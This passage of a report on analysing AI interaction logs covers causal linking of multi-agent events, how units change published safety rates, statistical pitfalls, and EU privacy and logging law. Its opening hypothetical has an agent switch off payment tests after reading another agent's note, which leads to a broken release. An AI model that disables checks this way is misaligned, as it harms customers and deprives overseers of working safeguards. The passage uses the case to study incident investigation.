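| 5 | Tue 02:01 | C | S2 | T2 | C reads the notes file |
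| 6 | Tue 02:02 | C | S2 | T2 | C switches off the payment tests |
| 7 | Tue 09:00 | A | S1 | T3 | Carla resumes her session and asks A to release the page |
| 8 | Tue 09:05 | A | S1 | T3 | A sends a message to release agent D |
| 9 | Tue 09:06 | D | S3 | T4 | D publishes the page |

The new page has a fault that the tests would have caught, and customers cannot pay. The log contains four agents, three sessions and four traces. A 30-minute threshold also gives three groups, but they differ from the three sessions. It puts Carla's Tuesday request with D's release and separates both from her Monday work.

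None of these groupings explains the fault. D's session contains a single event, and the 30-minute group that includes the release does not include C switching off the tests. An investigator has to connect B's note to C's decision and C's decision to the release, even though B never contacted C and C never contacted D.

A timer started C's run, so the user behind it is whoever set the timer, but the log of the run may not include that person's name. To find out who it was, the analyst would need an identifier for the schedule and a record of who created it. The analyst also has to choose whether to count C's nightly job as 30 episodes in a month, which is better for estimating how often the job fails, or as one, which is better for finding out how many jobs ever fail.

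### Trace and agent identifiers

Existing identifiers recover some of these connections. The session identifier links Carla's work on Monday and Tuesday, even though the software started a new trace when she came back. Parent identifiers link A to its subagent B. They could also link A's message to D's release if the message carried A's identifiers and D's software stored them.

Some systems already record such links. Wang and colleagues describe ReDel, which logs the messages between agents and which agent started which. Another system, by Mishra and colleagues, sends agents' requests to outside tools through a shared gateway, which records who delegated what. If A and D both used that gateway, it could connect the message to the release. It would not help with B's note, because B did not delegate anything to C.

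An agent identifier is a code that stays with an agent wherever it acts. Anthropic cites a 2024 study by Chan and colleagues that assessed such identifiers as one way to make agents more visible. If D's log included A's identifier, Carla's colleagues could identify the agent that asked for the release, even if the two agents belonged to different companies.

Someone first has to decide what counts as the same agent. If each start produces a new identifier, an agent started on Monday and again on Tuesday counts as two. If every copy of a program shares an identifier, 200 customer service agents running at the same time count as one. A log could avoid this choice by recording one code for the program and its settings and another for each running copy, so that an analyst could count either.

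Anthropic could also group API tool calls into runs, instead of judging them one by one, if customers' software attached a run code to every request. But it would depend on customers to attach the codes correctly and honestly, as it already does with the codes for individual users. Anthropic wants AI companies to work together on ways to link requests while protecting privacy.

### Joining events by cause

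To connect B's note to the fault, the investigator can draw a graph in which an arrow runs from one event to another if something the first produced was an input to the second. The episode for an event v is then that event and everything upstream of it:

E(v) = {v} ∪ {u : a path of arrows leads from u to v}

One path to the release at event 9 runs through A's message, and another runs from B's note through C's decision to switch off the tests. Tracing both paths back gives an episode of all nine events. The episode for event 6 contains only events 1 to 6.

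The investigator can draw the arrow from B's note to C only if the log records who wrote to the shared file, who read it and which version they read. If ten agents had written to the file and the log didn't record versions, the investigator would not know whose note C had found. The arrow from event 6 to event 9 is harder to draw because it depends on a test that did not run. If D's log shows that D checked for failed tests and got no results, the investigator can connect the two events. Otherwise, the investigator has to know that a test should have run at that point.

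Graphs like this can also connect too many events. If 500 runs read the notes file every night, an analyst who put all connected events in one episode would merge the 500 runs, even though most are otherwise unrelated. Following the arrows only backwards from each run avoids this, because its episode then includes B's note but not the other 499 runs that read it. The analyst can also follow the arrows forwards from the note to list every run it might have affected, which helps to find other shops with the same fault.

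An arrow means only that one event could have influenced another. C may have read the note and switched off the tests for a different reason. Rerunning C with and without the note can help check this. If C switches off the tests in 18 of 20 runs with the note and in one of 20 without it, the note very probably caused the difference. A single rerun would prove little, because agents' behavior varies between runs. OpenAI also notes that its own reruns could not perfectly reproduce the original conditions.

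Agent logs do not always record the links between events. Wang and colleagues list 16 studies that link events in these logs. Five use fixed rules, six use a language model, four train a model for the purpose, and one relies on people. A rule based on identifiers or file versions works only if the log has those fields. A language model can propose an arrow where those fields are missing, but it may connect two events only because they mention the same file. If the graph marks each arrow as recorded or inferred, an investigator can check whether the conclusion holds without the inferred ones.

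Graphs are better suited to explaining one incident than to calculating a rate. If B's note led to faults in 12 shops, the note belongs to 12 overlapping episodes, and an analyst who added up the events in those episodes would count it 12 times. Counting each run once is simpler for calculating a rate, using the graph only to decide which runs contributed to a fault.

### Counting agents that talk to each other

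When many agents exchange messages, even the number of participants depends on how "participant" is defined. Suppose 40 agents share a message board and one proposes deleting some old records. Twenty-five agents read the proposal, eight reply, and three delete records. An investigator could report 25, eight or three participants. Two of the eight replies might be objections, and one of the three agents that deleted records might never have replied.

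The number of messages is just as uncertain, since a post that 25 agents read could count as one message or as 25. If three of the 40 agents restarted during the exchange and received new identifiers, counting identifiers would give 43 agents. An investigator who records every post, reading and deletion can report each of these numbers separately. If the board stored only the posts, nobody could later find out which silent agents had read the proposal before the records disappeared.

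## How the choice of unit changes a safety statistic

A single log can give several correct rates for the same behaviour. Suppose that in one month a chatbot has 10,000 users, who send 1,000,000 messages in 100,000 sessions. A classifier flags 500 of the messages, which come from 200 sessions and 100 users.

| Unit | Flagged | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 500 | 1,000,000 | 0.05% |
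| Sessions | 200 | 100,000 | 0.2% |
| Users | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

The user rate is 20 times the message rate. A short formula connects the two:

user rate = message rate × (messages per user) / (flagged messages per flagged user)

Here that is 0.05% × 100 / 5 = 1%. Someone who knows only the message rate knows very little about the user rate. It could be anywhere from 0.01%, if one person sent all 500 flagged messages, to 5%, if 500 people sent one each.

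The user rate also depends on the length of the period, because one flagged message is enough to count a user for the whole month. Suppose all 10,000 people use the chatbot every week. If a different 25 of them send flagged messages each week, the weekly rate is 0.25%. If the same 100 do so every week, the weekly rate is 1%, the same as the monthly rate.

Classifier errors also affect the rows differently. Suppose the 500 flags are correct, but the classifier also wrongly flags 100 random messages, or one in 10,000. The message rate rises from 0.05% to 0.06%. Nearly all the false flags fall on people with no other flags, so the user rate rises from 1% to almost 2%. The linking errors described earlier, splits and merges, also change the user rate but not the message rate.

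A change in the product can change one rate without changing the others. If the chatbot starts ending every session at the first flagged message, the number of flagged messages falls from 500 to 200, and the message rate falls by about 60%. The session and user rates stay the same.

The choice of unit can even change a ranking. Anthropic redacted or removed some clusters before giving three outside groups their results on Claude conversations. The Oxford group lost the largest share of clusters, at 3.33%, compared with 1.9% for Stanford and 1.8% for METR. But when Anthropic counted the conversations in those clusters, Stanford had lost the largest share, at 4.28%, compared with 3.85% for Oxford and 2.96% for METR.

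### OpenAI's figures on suicide and psychosis

The best-known safety rates for a chatbot come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October. It gives two rates for each of three concerns:

| Concern | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07%: possible signs of an emergency | 0.01%: the same |
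| Suicide | 0.15%: conversations with explicit indicators of potential planning or intent | 0.05%: explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15%: potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03%: the same |

In the suicide row, the numerators differ as well as the denominators. The message figure includes implicit indicators and suicidal ideation, which can mean thoughts of suicide without a plan. Someone who hints at such thoughts could add to the message figure without being counted in the 0.15% of users. An analyst therefore cannot use the two figures to calculate how many such messages each of those users sends.

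The other two rows allow a rough calculation. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites OpenAI's earlier usage figures of about 700 million weekly users and 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 messages per user. The formula gives about four flagged messages a week for each user with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about five for each user with signs of emotional reliance. The first result could be from two to six, because OpenAI rounded the 0.01% figure to one significant digit.

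Classification errors also accumulate across a user's messages. If each user sends 26 messages a week, a classifier that wrongly flags one message in 10,000 would flag about 0.26% of users who showed no sign of suicidal intent, more than the 0.15% of users that OpenAI reports. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough real cases, and that small differences in method can change the results substantially. It may have corrected for these errors, but it does not publish an error rate, so its percentages are best read as rough estimates.

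Some users and messages count towards more than one concern. The three user rates add up to 0.37%, but the share of users with at least one concern could be as low as 0.15%. Futurism, a technology news site, reported that 2.4 million people were confiding in ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. That is 0.3% of the 800 million weekly users it cited, apparently because someone had added the emotional reliance group to the suicide group. The correct figure would have been 1.2 million. Another site, DIGIT, reported the 0.05% as a share of conversations instead of messages. If conversations average ten messages and the relevant messages cluster as they do in the invented example, the rate by conversation would be four times the rate by message.

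### Later figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) multiplied the 0.15% figure by 900 million users to get 1.35 million people a week. The calculation assumes that the rate had not changed in ten months, although OpenAI had warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and its users' behaviour changed.

OpenAI's more recent figures mostly measure other things. According to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), almost 90% of teenage users turn to ChatGPT in a given week to learn something, look up information, build a skill or get work done. This rate is per user, so a teenager who asks one homework question still counts, even if they use ChatGPT for something else the rest of the week.

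In October, OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports two of its rates, which use different units. Fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours straight, and in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. The first rate depends on how long a pause must be to count as an interruption. In the second, a teenager who gets 20 reminders counts 20 times, so the rate could be close to half even if most teenagers stop when reminded and a few heavy users never do.

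Some published percentages come from tests but are easy to mistake for rates in real use. In simulated long conversations about self-harm, OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses, up from 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. If failures were independent, a conversation with 50 responses would still have about a 40% chance of containing at least one failure.

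Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of conversations with several turns. If each reply has a 98.6% chance of being appropriate, the chance of 11 appropriate replies in a row is also about 86%, so the model could score lower on conversations without getting worse as they go on. This is only a possible explanation, because the conversation test also covers different behaviour, such as whether Claude asks clarifying questions.

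*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison for rates in real use. It studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers, several of them at Anthropic, looked for conversations that could distort people's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, for instance where Claude confirmed a delusion. About one conversation in 300 had signs that the user was severely vulnerable, such as an acute crisis.

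These rates do not show that Claude's users are in greater distress than OpenAI's, even though one in 300 is more than twice 0.15%. Severe vulnerability is a broader category than explicit suicidal intent, and the two companies counted different units. Sharma and colleagues did not link conversations by user, so they cannot give a user rate. They estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs, but the number of people involved could be much smaller.

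OpenAI has since acknowledged that signs of risk can be spread across messages and become clear only over time. A classifier that scores each message separately would flag none of those messages, so their measured rate of risk would be zero.

### Heavy users in a sample of events

When an analyst samples events at random, heavy users supply most of the sample. Suppose 100 companies each deploy one agent through an API. Ninety of the agents make 10 tool calls each, and the other ten make 1,000 each. Those ten agents make 10,000 of the 10,900 calls, or 92%.

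Statisticians call this size-biased sampling because a deployment's chance of being picked is proportional to its size. If a person approves every call in the 90 small deployments and none in the ten large ones, 90% of deployments have human approval but only 8% of calls do. Anthropic's 73% figure for human involvement is also a share of tool calls.

A random sample of 1,000 WildChat conversations would include around 200 from the addresses that Hicke and Tomlinson filtered out, but a random sample of 1,000 addresses would include only about two of those addresses.

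An analyst who knows how many calls each deployment made can correct for this by dividing each sampled call's weight by that number. The 900 calls from small deployments then count as 90 deployments, and the 10,000 from large ones as ten. But a sample of 100 calls would contain only about eight from small deployments, and those eight would have to represent 90% of the companies. The correction is impossible if the log does not show which calls belong to the same deployment.

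If every unapproved call carries some risk, the share of calls is a better guide to the total risk than the share of deployments. But a regulator who wants to know how many companies have adopted human approval needs the share of deployments.

### Repeated events from one user

A million messages from 10,000 people tell an analyst less than a million messages from a million people, because one person's messages tend to be alike. The design effect measures how much this increases the variance of an estimate:

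design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of events from each user in the sample, and r is the correlation between two events from the same user. The formula comes from the variance of a user's total. Each of the m events adds a variance of σ², and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of rσ². The variance of the total is therefore mσ²[1 + (m − 1)r], compared with mσ² if the events were independent.

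With m = 100 and r = 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, which multiplies the standard error by √5.95, or about 2.4. An analyst who treated the 500 flagged messages in the invented example as independent would report a 95% interval of 0.046% to 0.054% for the message rate. The corrected interval is 0.039% to 0.061%.

A correlation of 0.05 is realistic for that example. If each of the 100 flagged users sent five flagged messages, the standard error of the 500-message count is about 5 × √100 = 50 messages instead of √500 ≈ 22. That is 2.2 times as large, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.04.

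The effect can be severe in studies with few people. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) analyses 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates, about 293 each. If r were 0.05, those messages would estimate a rate about as precisely as 680 independent ones. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) has 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which would be equivalent to about 22,000 independent conversations at the same r. The value of r was not measured in either dataset, and it can differ between behaviours. It is probably higher for a persistent worry than for a translation request.

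The simple formula assumes every user has the same number of events. When the numbers vary, an analyst should replace m with the average size weighted by events, Σmᵢ² / Σmᵢ. For the 100 deployments above, the ordinary average is 109 calls, but the weighted average is about 918. With r = 0.05, using the weighted average raises the design effect from 6.4 to about 47.

Published intervals may not account for people who contribute several conversations. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, with a 95% interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. That is about 720 conversations, and treating them as independent gives almost the same interval. The published interval is about right if nearly everyone in the sample contributed only one conversation, but it should be about twice as wide if the affected people each contributed four.

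One solution is to calculate a figure for each person first and then compare people. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) does this for two groups with different levels of depression symptoms. In one comparison, loneliness or isolation made up an average of 0.8% of a person's history in one group and 2.2% in the other. Someone with 5,000 chats has no more influence on these averages than someone with 50. However, the averages don't measure what share of all chats concern loneliness.

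### How flexible definitions produce false findings

Suppose a developer releases a new model and an analyst wants to know whether misuse has changed. The analyst could use one of three inactivity thresholds, define users in one of three ways, keep or remove traffic that looks automated, and count all flags or only severe ones. That gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 versions of the same test.

If the new model has changed nothing, each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference anyway. For 36 independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is:

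1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 84%

The 36 versions here use the same events, so their results would tend to agree, and the chance of at least one false positive would usually be lower than if the results were independent. If all 36 always agreed, it would be 5%. The analyst could require a p-value below 0.05 / 36, or about 0.0014, which keeps the overall chance at or below 5% however correlated the results are.

Ignoring repeated events makes false findings more likely in each test. If the true standard error is 2.4 times the one the analyst uses, a test meant to give a false finding 5% of the time gives one about 42% of the time.

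An analyst can have the same problem after running only one test. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes researchers who make sensible choices after seeing the data, but who would have made different, equally sensible choices if the data had come out differently. Gelman and Loken regret having used the word "fishing" for this, because it suggests that the researchers knowingly tried one comparison after another.

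Gelman and Loken discuss a study that found women were more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility. It compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. A study of voting intentions, published in the same journal in the same year, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. Each found a statistically significant result with its own choice of days. The clothing researchers replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken accept this, but answer that one scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical ones. For example, a difference only for pink, or only among younger women, would also have fitted the theory.

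A safety analyst could do the same. Suppose the new model makes no difference to misuse overall, but the analyst notices that misuse rose in sessions with tool calls. The rise seems reasonable because the new model is better at using tools, so the analyst tests only those sessions and reports the result. A rise among new users would have been just as easy to explain. The correction for 36 tests does not help, because the analyst ran one test and has no list of the others they might have run.

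Choices made while cleaning the data also create forking paths (*Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis*, a 2018 post on Gelman's blog). For interaction logs, data processing includes most of the work of defining sessions and users.

Flexible analysis can be a problem even in large logs. Gelman and Loken write that it would not be a huge problem with large real differences, large samples and little measurement error, but a log with a million messages may contain only 100 flagged users, which is a small sample. Chance matters less for common behaviour. Even then, a change in definition can shift a rate by several per cent, and with a million messages almost any such shift will be statistically significant.

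### Exploring one part of the log and testing on another

The most direct remedy is to explore one part of the log and test any patterns found there on another part. The analyst can divide the log by time, as in the earlier March and April example, or by user, with a random half of the accounts set aside for testing.

Dividing individual messages at random would work less well because most users would have messages in both halves, so a pattern that came from one person's habits would appear to be confirmed. Dividing by user prevents this if the analyst has linked each user's accounts correctly. A person with 100 unlinked accounts would have about 50 in each half, so their campaign could still be mistaken for a general pattern.

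Both halves also come from the same period and the same product. If a jailbreaking prompt became popular that month, both halves would contain it, and the test would not show whether people still used it a month later. Splitting the data also leaves less of it for the test. With 50 flagged users among 5,000 instead of 100 among 10,000, the margin of error around a user rate of 1% grows from about 0.2 to 0.28 percentage points.

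Splitting the data by time period tests whether a pattern lasts, but other things, such as the mix of requests, can change between periods. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice is now the largest category of ChatGPT requests, at 28.1%. Suppose a classifier flags 0.2% of requests for advice and 0.02% of all others. If advice grew from 20% to 28% of requests, the overall rate would rise by about a quarter, from 0.056% to about 0.070%, even though the rate within each category stayed the same.

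An analyst can check for this by comparing rates within each category. Sharma and colleagues did so for more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used rated interactions because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary chats. Interactions with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions became more common, including within the highest-risk subjects, so a change in subjects could not fully explain the rise. But people might have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people might have started to leave ratings. The researchers could not separate these explanations, or attribute the rise to the new models Anthropic released during the period.

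The classifier may also change between the two parts. OpenAI cautions that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones for this reason. A developer that still has the text can avoid this by running the same version of the classifier on both months.

### Fixing definitions before the test

Setting aside part of the log helps only if the analyst writes down the definitions before opening that part. A plan to "compare the share of misusing users before and after the release" is too vague. The plan needs to specify the dates, the version of the classifier, how many flags make someone a misusing user, how to link accounts, and what to do with events that have no account code. Otherwise the analyst can still choose among the 36 versions during the test.

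Following a common convention is not enough either. The researchers in the clothing study said that using days 6–14 was standard in their field, but Gelman and Loken point out that others in the field used different days.

A definition fixed in advance can still be bad. For example, a 30-minute threshold is a poor choice for a coding agent that often runs 40-minute tests. Reporting the planned result alongside a corrected result labeled as exploratory is better than quietly replacing the definition.

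### Reporting the result under every reasonable definition

In a multiverse analysis, the researcher repeats an analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. For the new model, that would mean publishing all 36 differences instead of one. Readers could then see whether the difference disappears when, say, the analyst removes automated traffic.

Several studies check, to a small extent, whether their choice of unit affects their results. Shi and colleagues recalculated the monthly share of ChatGPT sessions that led to an outside visit, using session thresholds of 30 minutes and five hours, and it changed little. This is good evidence that their one-hour threshold did not produce the result, but they are still comparing ChatGPT sessions with single Google queries.

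*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* repeats its comparison on several subsets of people. Across these subsets, the average share for loneliness or isolation stayed between 0.7% and 0.9% in one group and between 2.2% and 3.2% in the other, so the result does not depend on which people are excluded.

Agreement between versions can look more convincing than it is. If misuse rises in 30 of the 36 versions, the 30 results are not independent, because they all use the same events. The count also depends on which definitions the analyst considers reasonable. For example, adding thresholds of 31, 32 and 33 minutes would produce many more results that agree with the 30-minute one. And if the classifier mislabels crime fiction as criminal planning, every version will contain the same error.

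### Checking a sample by hand

People can find such mistakes by reading some of the flagged messages. Suppose they read 200 of the 500 in the invented example and judge that 150 were flagged correctly. This suggests that about 75% of all the flags are correct, with a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. The analyst can then reduce the estimate from 500 messages to about 375.

It is much harder to find out how many messages the classifier missed. If reviewers read 1,000 of the 999,500 unflagged messages and find no misuse, the rate of misuse among unflagged messages could still be as high as about 0.3%. That would be about 3,000 missed messages, roughly six times as many as the classifier flagged. Reviewers can improve on this by focusing on messages the classifier nearly flagged, but they will still overlook any misuse that it rates as completely harmless.

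To estimate a user rate, reviewers should sample users as well as messages. If one person sent 100 of 500 flagged messages, a random sample of 200 messages would contain about 40 of theirs, so reviewers would learn a lot about that person and less about the others.

Reviewers also disagree. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether ChatGPT's responses to people in distress were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Agreement rates also depend on how strictly researchers define agreement. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their classifier's ratings were within one severity level of a human rating. A classifier that rated every severe case as moderate could still score 100% on that measure, even though its rate of severe cases would be zero.

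## What privacy law allows when the purpose is not yet fixed

An analyst can define a session or a misusing user just before running a test, but European data protection law requires a company to settle its purpose for collecting personal data much earlier. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to AI developers that offer services to people in the EU, wherever the developers are based. It covers most interaction logs, because a chat linked to an account code is still personal data if the developer can trace the code to a person.

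A purpose is broader than a hypothesis or a unit of analysis. A developer that records chats to detect fraud can change the inactivity threshold that ends a session from 30 minutes to two hours, or look for a kind of fraud it had not anticipated, without changing its purpose. If it uses the same chats to work out which customers would pay for a subscription, it has a new purpose. Recording chats before deciding how to analyze them is therefore not unlawful in itself. It becomes a legal problem when the developer cannot say why it is recording, or gives a reason so broad that any later use would fit.

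### The three rules in Article 5

The purpose limitation principle in Article 5 of the GDPR requires a company to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and prohibits it from reusing the data in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Data minimisation restricts the company to data necessary for the purpose, and storage limitation requires it to stop keeping the data in identifiable form once they are no longer needed for that purpose.

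In a 2013 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities listed "IT-security purposes" and "future research" as examples of purposes that are usually too vague without more detail. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of national regulators, recommends minimising data by defining precise collection criteria before collecting anything and filtering out unnecessary data. The draft is about scraping websites to train AI, but minimisation applies to logs too. A developer looking for jailbreaks probably needs the text of prompts, but would find it harder to justify collecting each user's exact location.

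In a Hungarian case, the rules on purpose limitation and storage limitation led to different answers about the same data. In 2018 the internet provider Digi copied customers' details into a test database to fix a technical fault, then kept the copy for almost 18 months. An ethical hacker gained access to the data of about 322,000 people in it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that purpose limitation did not prohibit such a copy, since fixing faults can be compatible with providing the service, but that storage limitation prohibited keeping it after the tests and repairs were finished. An AI developer that copies a month of chats to investigate a fault and forgets to delete the copy would be in a similar position.

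### Legitimate interests

A company also needs one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Consent works poorly for safety logging because anyone planning misuse would refuse. Developers are more likely to rely on legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f), which has three conditions. The company must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

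The first condition for relying on legitimate interests excludes much speculative logging. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* explains that the interest must be lawful, precisely stated, and real and present rather than speculative. A company cannot weigh an interest it has not defined against its users' rights. In a 2024 opinion, the EDPB accepted that legitimate interests can in principle support developing and deploying AI models, but only after a case-by-case assessment.

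Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, religion and sex lives. Article 9 prohibits processing such sensitive data unless a separate exception applies, such as explicit consent, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to keep every chat, even if they have a good definition of misuse.

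When a business sends its customers' prompts through an API, the developer often acts as a "processor", handling the data on the business's instructions. If the developer then explores the logs for its own purposes, it becomes responsible for that use and needs its own legal basis.

### Detecting misuse, improving safety and future research

"Detecting misuse" is the strongest of the three purposes, and the GDPR's introductory text recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest. The 2013 opinion suggests that the phrase alone would still be too vague. A developer could instead state that it records prompts and tool calls to detect attempts at intrusion, fraud or weapons development, including attempts that use methods it does not yet know about. This statement specifies the harms but leaves open which patterns to look for, as exploratory analysis requires.

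Necessity is harder to show. If a running count of similar prompts would catch a known attack, the developer does not need to keep the text to detect that attack. The possibility of unknown attacks is a better reason to keep text, but mostly for a short time, because it applies equally to every harmless chat. If analysts later decide to link accounts through payment details or writing style, they should repeat the balancing exercise, because linking is more intrusive even when the purpose stays the same.

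"Improving safety" could include both correcting a classifier that flags résumés and training the next model on everybody's chats. The Italian technology site ilSoftware.it likewise points out in *GDPR, l'UE apre all'AI senza consenso* that a company cannot make every use of its data lawful by declaring a general wish to improve its products.

For a new use that has neither consent nor a specific law behind it, Article 6(4) lists five things to consider. Suppose a developer recorded chats to run its service and detect misuse, and now wants to study whether lonely users become attached to the chatbot:

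| Factor in Article 6(4) | Applied to the study of lonely users |
|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Moderate, since both concern harm from the product |
| Context and relationship | Users confided in a chatbot and may not expect a study |
| Nature of the data | Likely to include mental health, so Article 9 applies as well |
| Consequences for people | Small for published averages, large if the developer acts on individual accounts |
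| Safeguards | Codes instead of names, few readers, early deletion |

The table does not produce a score. There is a reasonable case that a study publishing only averages is compatible with the original purpose, although it would still need an exception for the health data. Using the same chats to offer lonely people a paid companion would fail on nearly every row. The classifier is closely linked to the original purpose, and the developer needs only the flagged résumés and some comparable chats. In each case, the developer has to tell users about the new purpose before using their data for it.

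"Possible future research" is harder to justify as a purpose than it looks, although the GDPR makes several allowances for research. Article 5 treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if researchers follow the safeguards in Article 89. These include minimisation, often by replacing names with codes, and a duty to use data that do not identify anyone if the research can be done that way. National law may also relax some individual rights, such as the right to object. The GDPR's introductory text says that scientists often cannot state their full purpose when they collect data, and suggests that people could consent to an area of research instead.

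But these provisions mainly help with reusing data that a company already holds lawfully. They are a weak justification for collecting data in case it is later useful for research. The longer storage period applies only to data that the company will process *solely* for research, archiving or statistics, so a log that staff also use to ban accounts does not qualify. It is also doubtful whether much corporate research counts. Privately funded work can be scientific research, but the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, argued in 2020 that the special rules are for work meant to increase society's knowledge rather than mainly to serve private interests. A published study of self-harm conversations fits that description better than an internal report on what keeps users subscribed.

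### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The rules may soon become less strict for AI companies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would recognise developing and operating AI as a legitimate interest. Companies would still have to show that the processing was necessary and proportionate, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes revisions to GDPR and other digital rules*.

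In May, a compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, removed the clause from the articles and left only a mention in the explanatory recitals. It also removed a proposed narrowing of what counts as personal data (Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) describes both deletions). Ireland, which took over the presidency in July, put the clause back in September as Article 88 bis. The governments agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). As of 24 November, talks were still waiting for the European Parliament to adopt its position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Members of the Parliament have tabled over 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, by noyb's count in *Ranking*. The existing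 GDPR applies until the two sides agree and a new law takes effect.

In *AI*, the privacy campaign group noyb claims that the clause would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. That goes further than the legal analysis on European Law Blog, which found the three-part test formally intact in the draft of 2 October. The concern in that analysis is that if legislators declare a whole technology's interests legitimate in advance, companies no longer have to define and defend a particular interest, and a vague interest is difficult to weigh against anyone's rights. The word "operation" would also extend the clause to users' prompts and any details about other people in them.

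The change would make little difference to misuse detection, since a well-described safety purpose already meets the first condition. It would help a company with a vague purpose much more. Sensitive data are a partial exception. The October draft has a separate allowance for sensitive data that remain in AI systems, but its explanatory text excludes data that people provide while using a system. A user's question about their HIV treatment would therefore still need another justification.

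The Council also wants a new Article 25a on pseudonymised data, which uses codes in place of names. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the same data could be personal for the company that holds the key to those codes, but not for an independent recipient with no realistic way of identifying anyone. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, published in July, take a similar approach. According to Mondaq's *Privacy Corner*, the guidelines make an exception for processors, who must treat data as personal whenever the company instructing them could identify people.

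Suppose a developer removes names from its logs, scrambles the account codes and sends the result to a university. The GDPR might not apply to the university's copy if the university designs its own study and cannot identify anyone. It does apply if the university analyses the logs on the developer's instructions. Chat logs are hard to make anonymous because users write identifying details into the text itself. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the Council would also support research with a common definition and exemptions from some duties. Those changes would not make a log anonymous if people could still be identified from it.

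### Duties to keep logs under the AI Act

By contrast, other EU rules require some logging. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and check how it is working. Under Article 19, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work.

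Many AI products are outside these rules. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use is on a list that includes recruitment, education, credit scoring and policing. A general chat assistant is not high-risk merely because somebody could ask it about a job applicant. An employer that adapts the assistant to rank applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system.

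| Use of AI | High-risk? | Six-month minimum applies from |
|---|---|---|
| General chat assistant | Not automatically | No minimum under these articles |
| System that ranks job applicants | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a lift that needs outside certification | Yes | 2 August 2028 |

The dates in the table are later than those in the original Act because amendments postponed them. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A statement by the Council of the EU (2026) confirms the 2028 date for regulated products.

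Six months is much longer than the 30 days for which developers commonly keep API text, but the two periods may apply to different records. Article 12 requires logs of events relevant to risk, which need not include complete prompts. A recruitment system might record the time, the model version, the score and the name of the person who overruled the score, and leave the CV in the employer's own files. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the Act does list minimum contents, including the start and end of each use, so the provider has to decide what counts as one use before recording anything.

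The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A duty to keep a log does not authorise every use of it. An employer that stores applicants' scores to comply with the Act would still need a compatible purpose, or a new legal ground, to use them to predict who will ask for a pay rise.

### What incident investigators need

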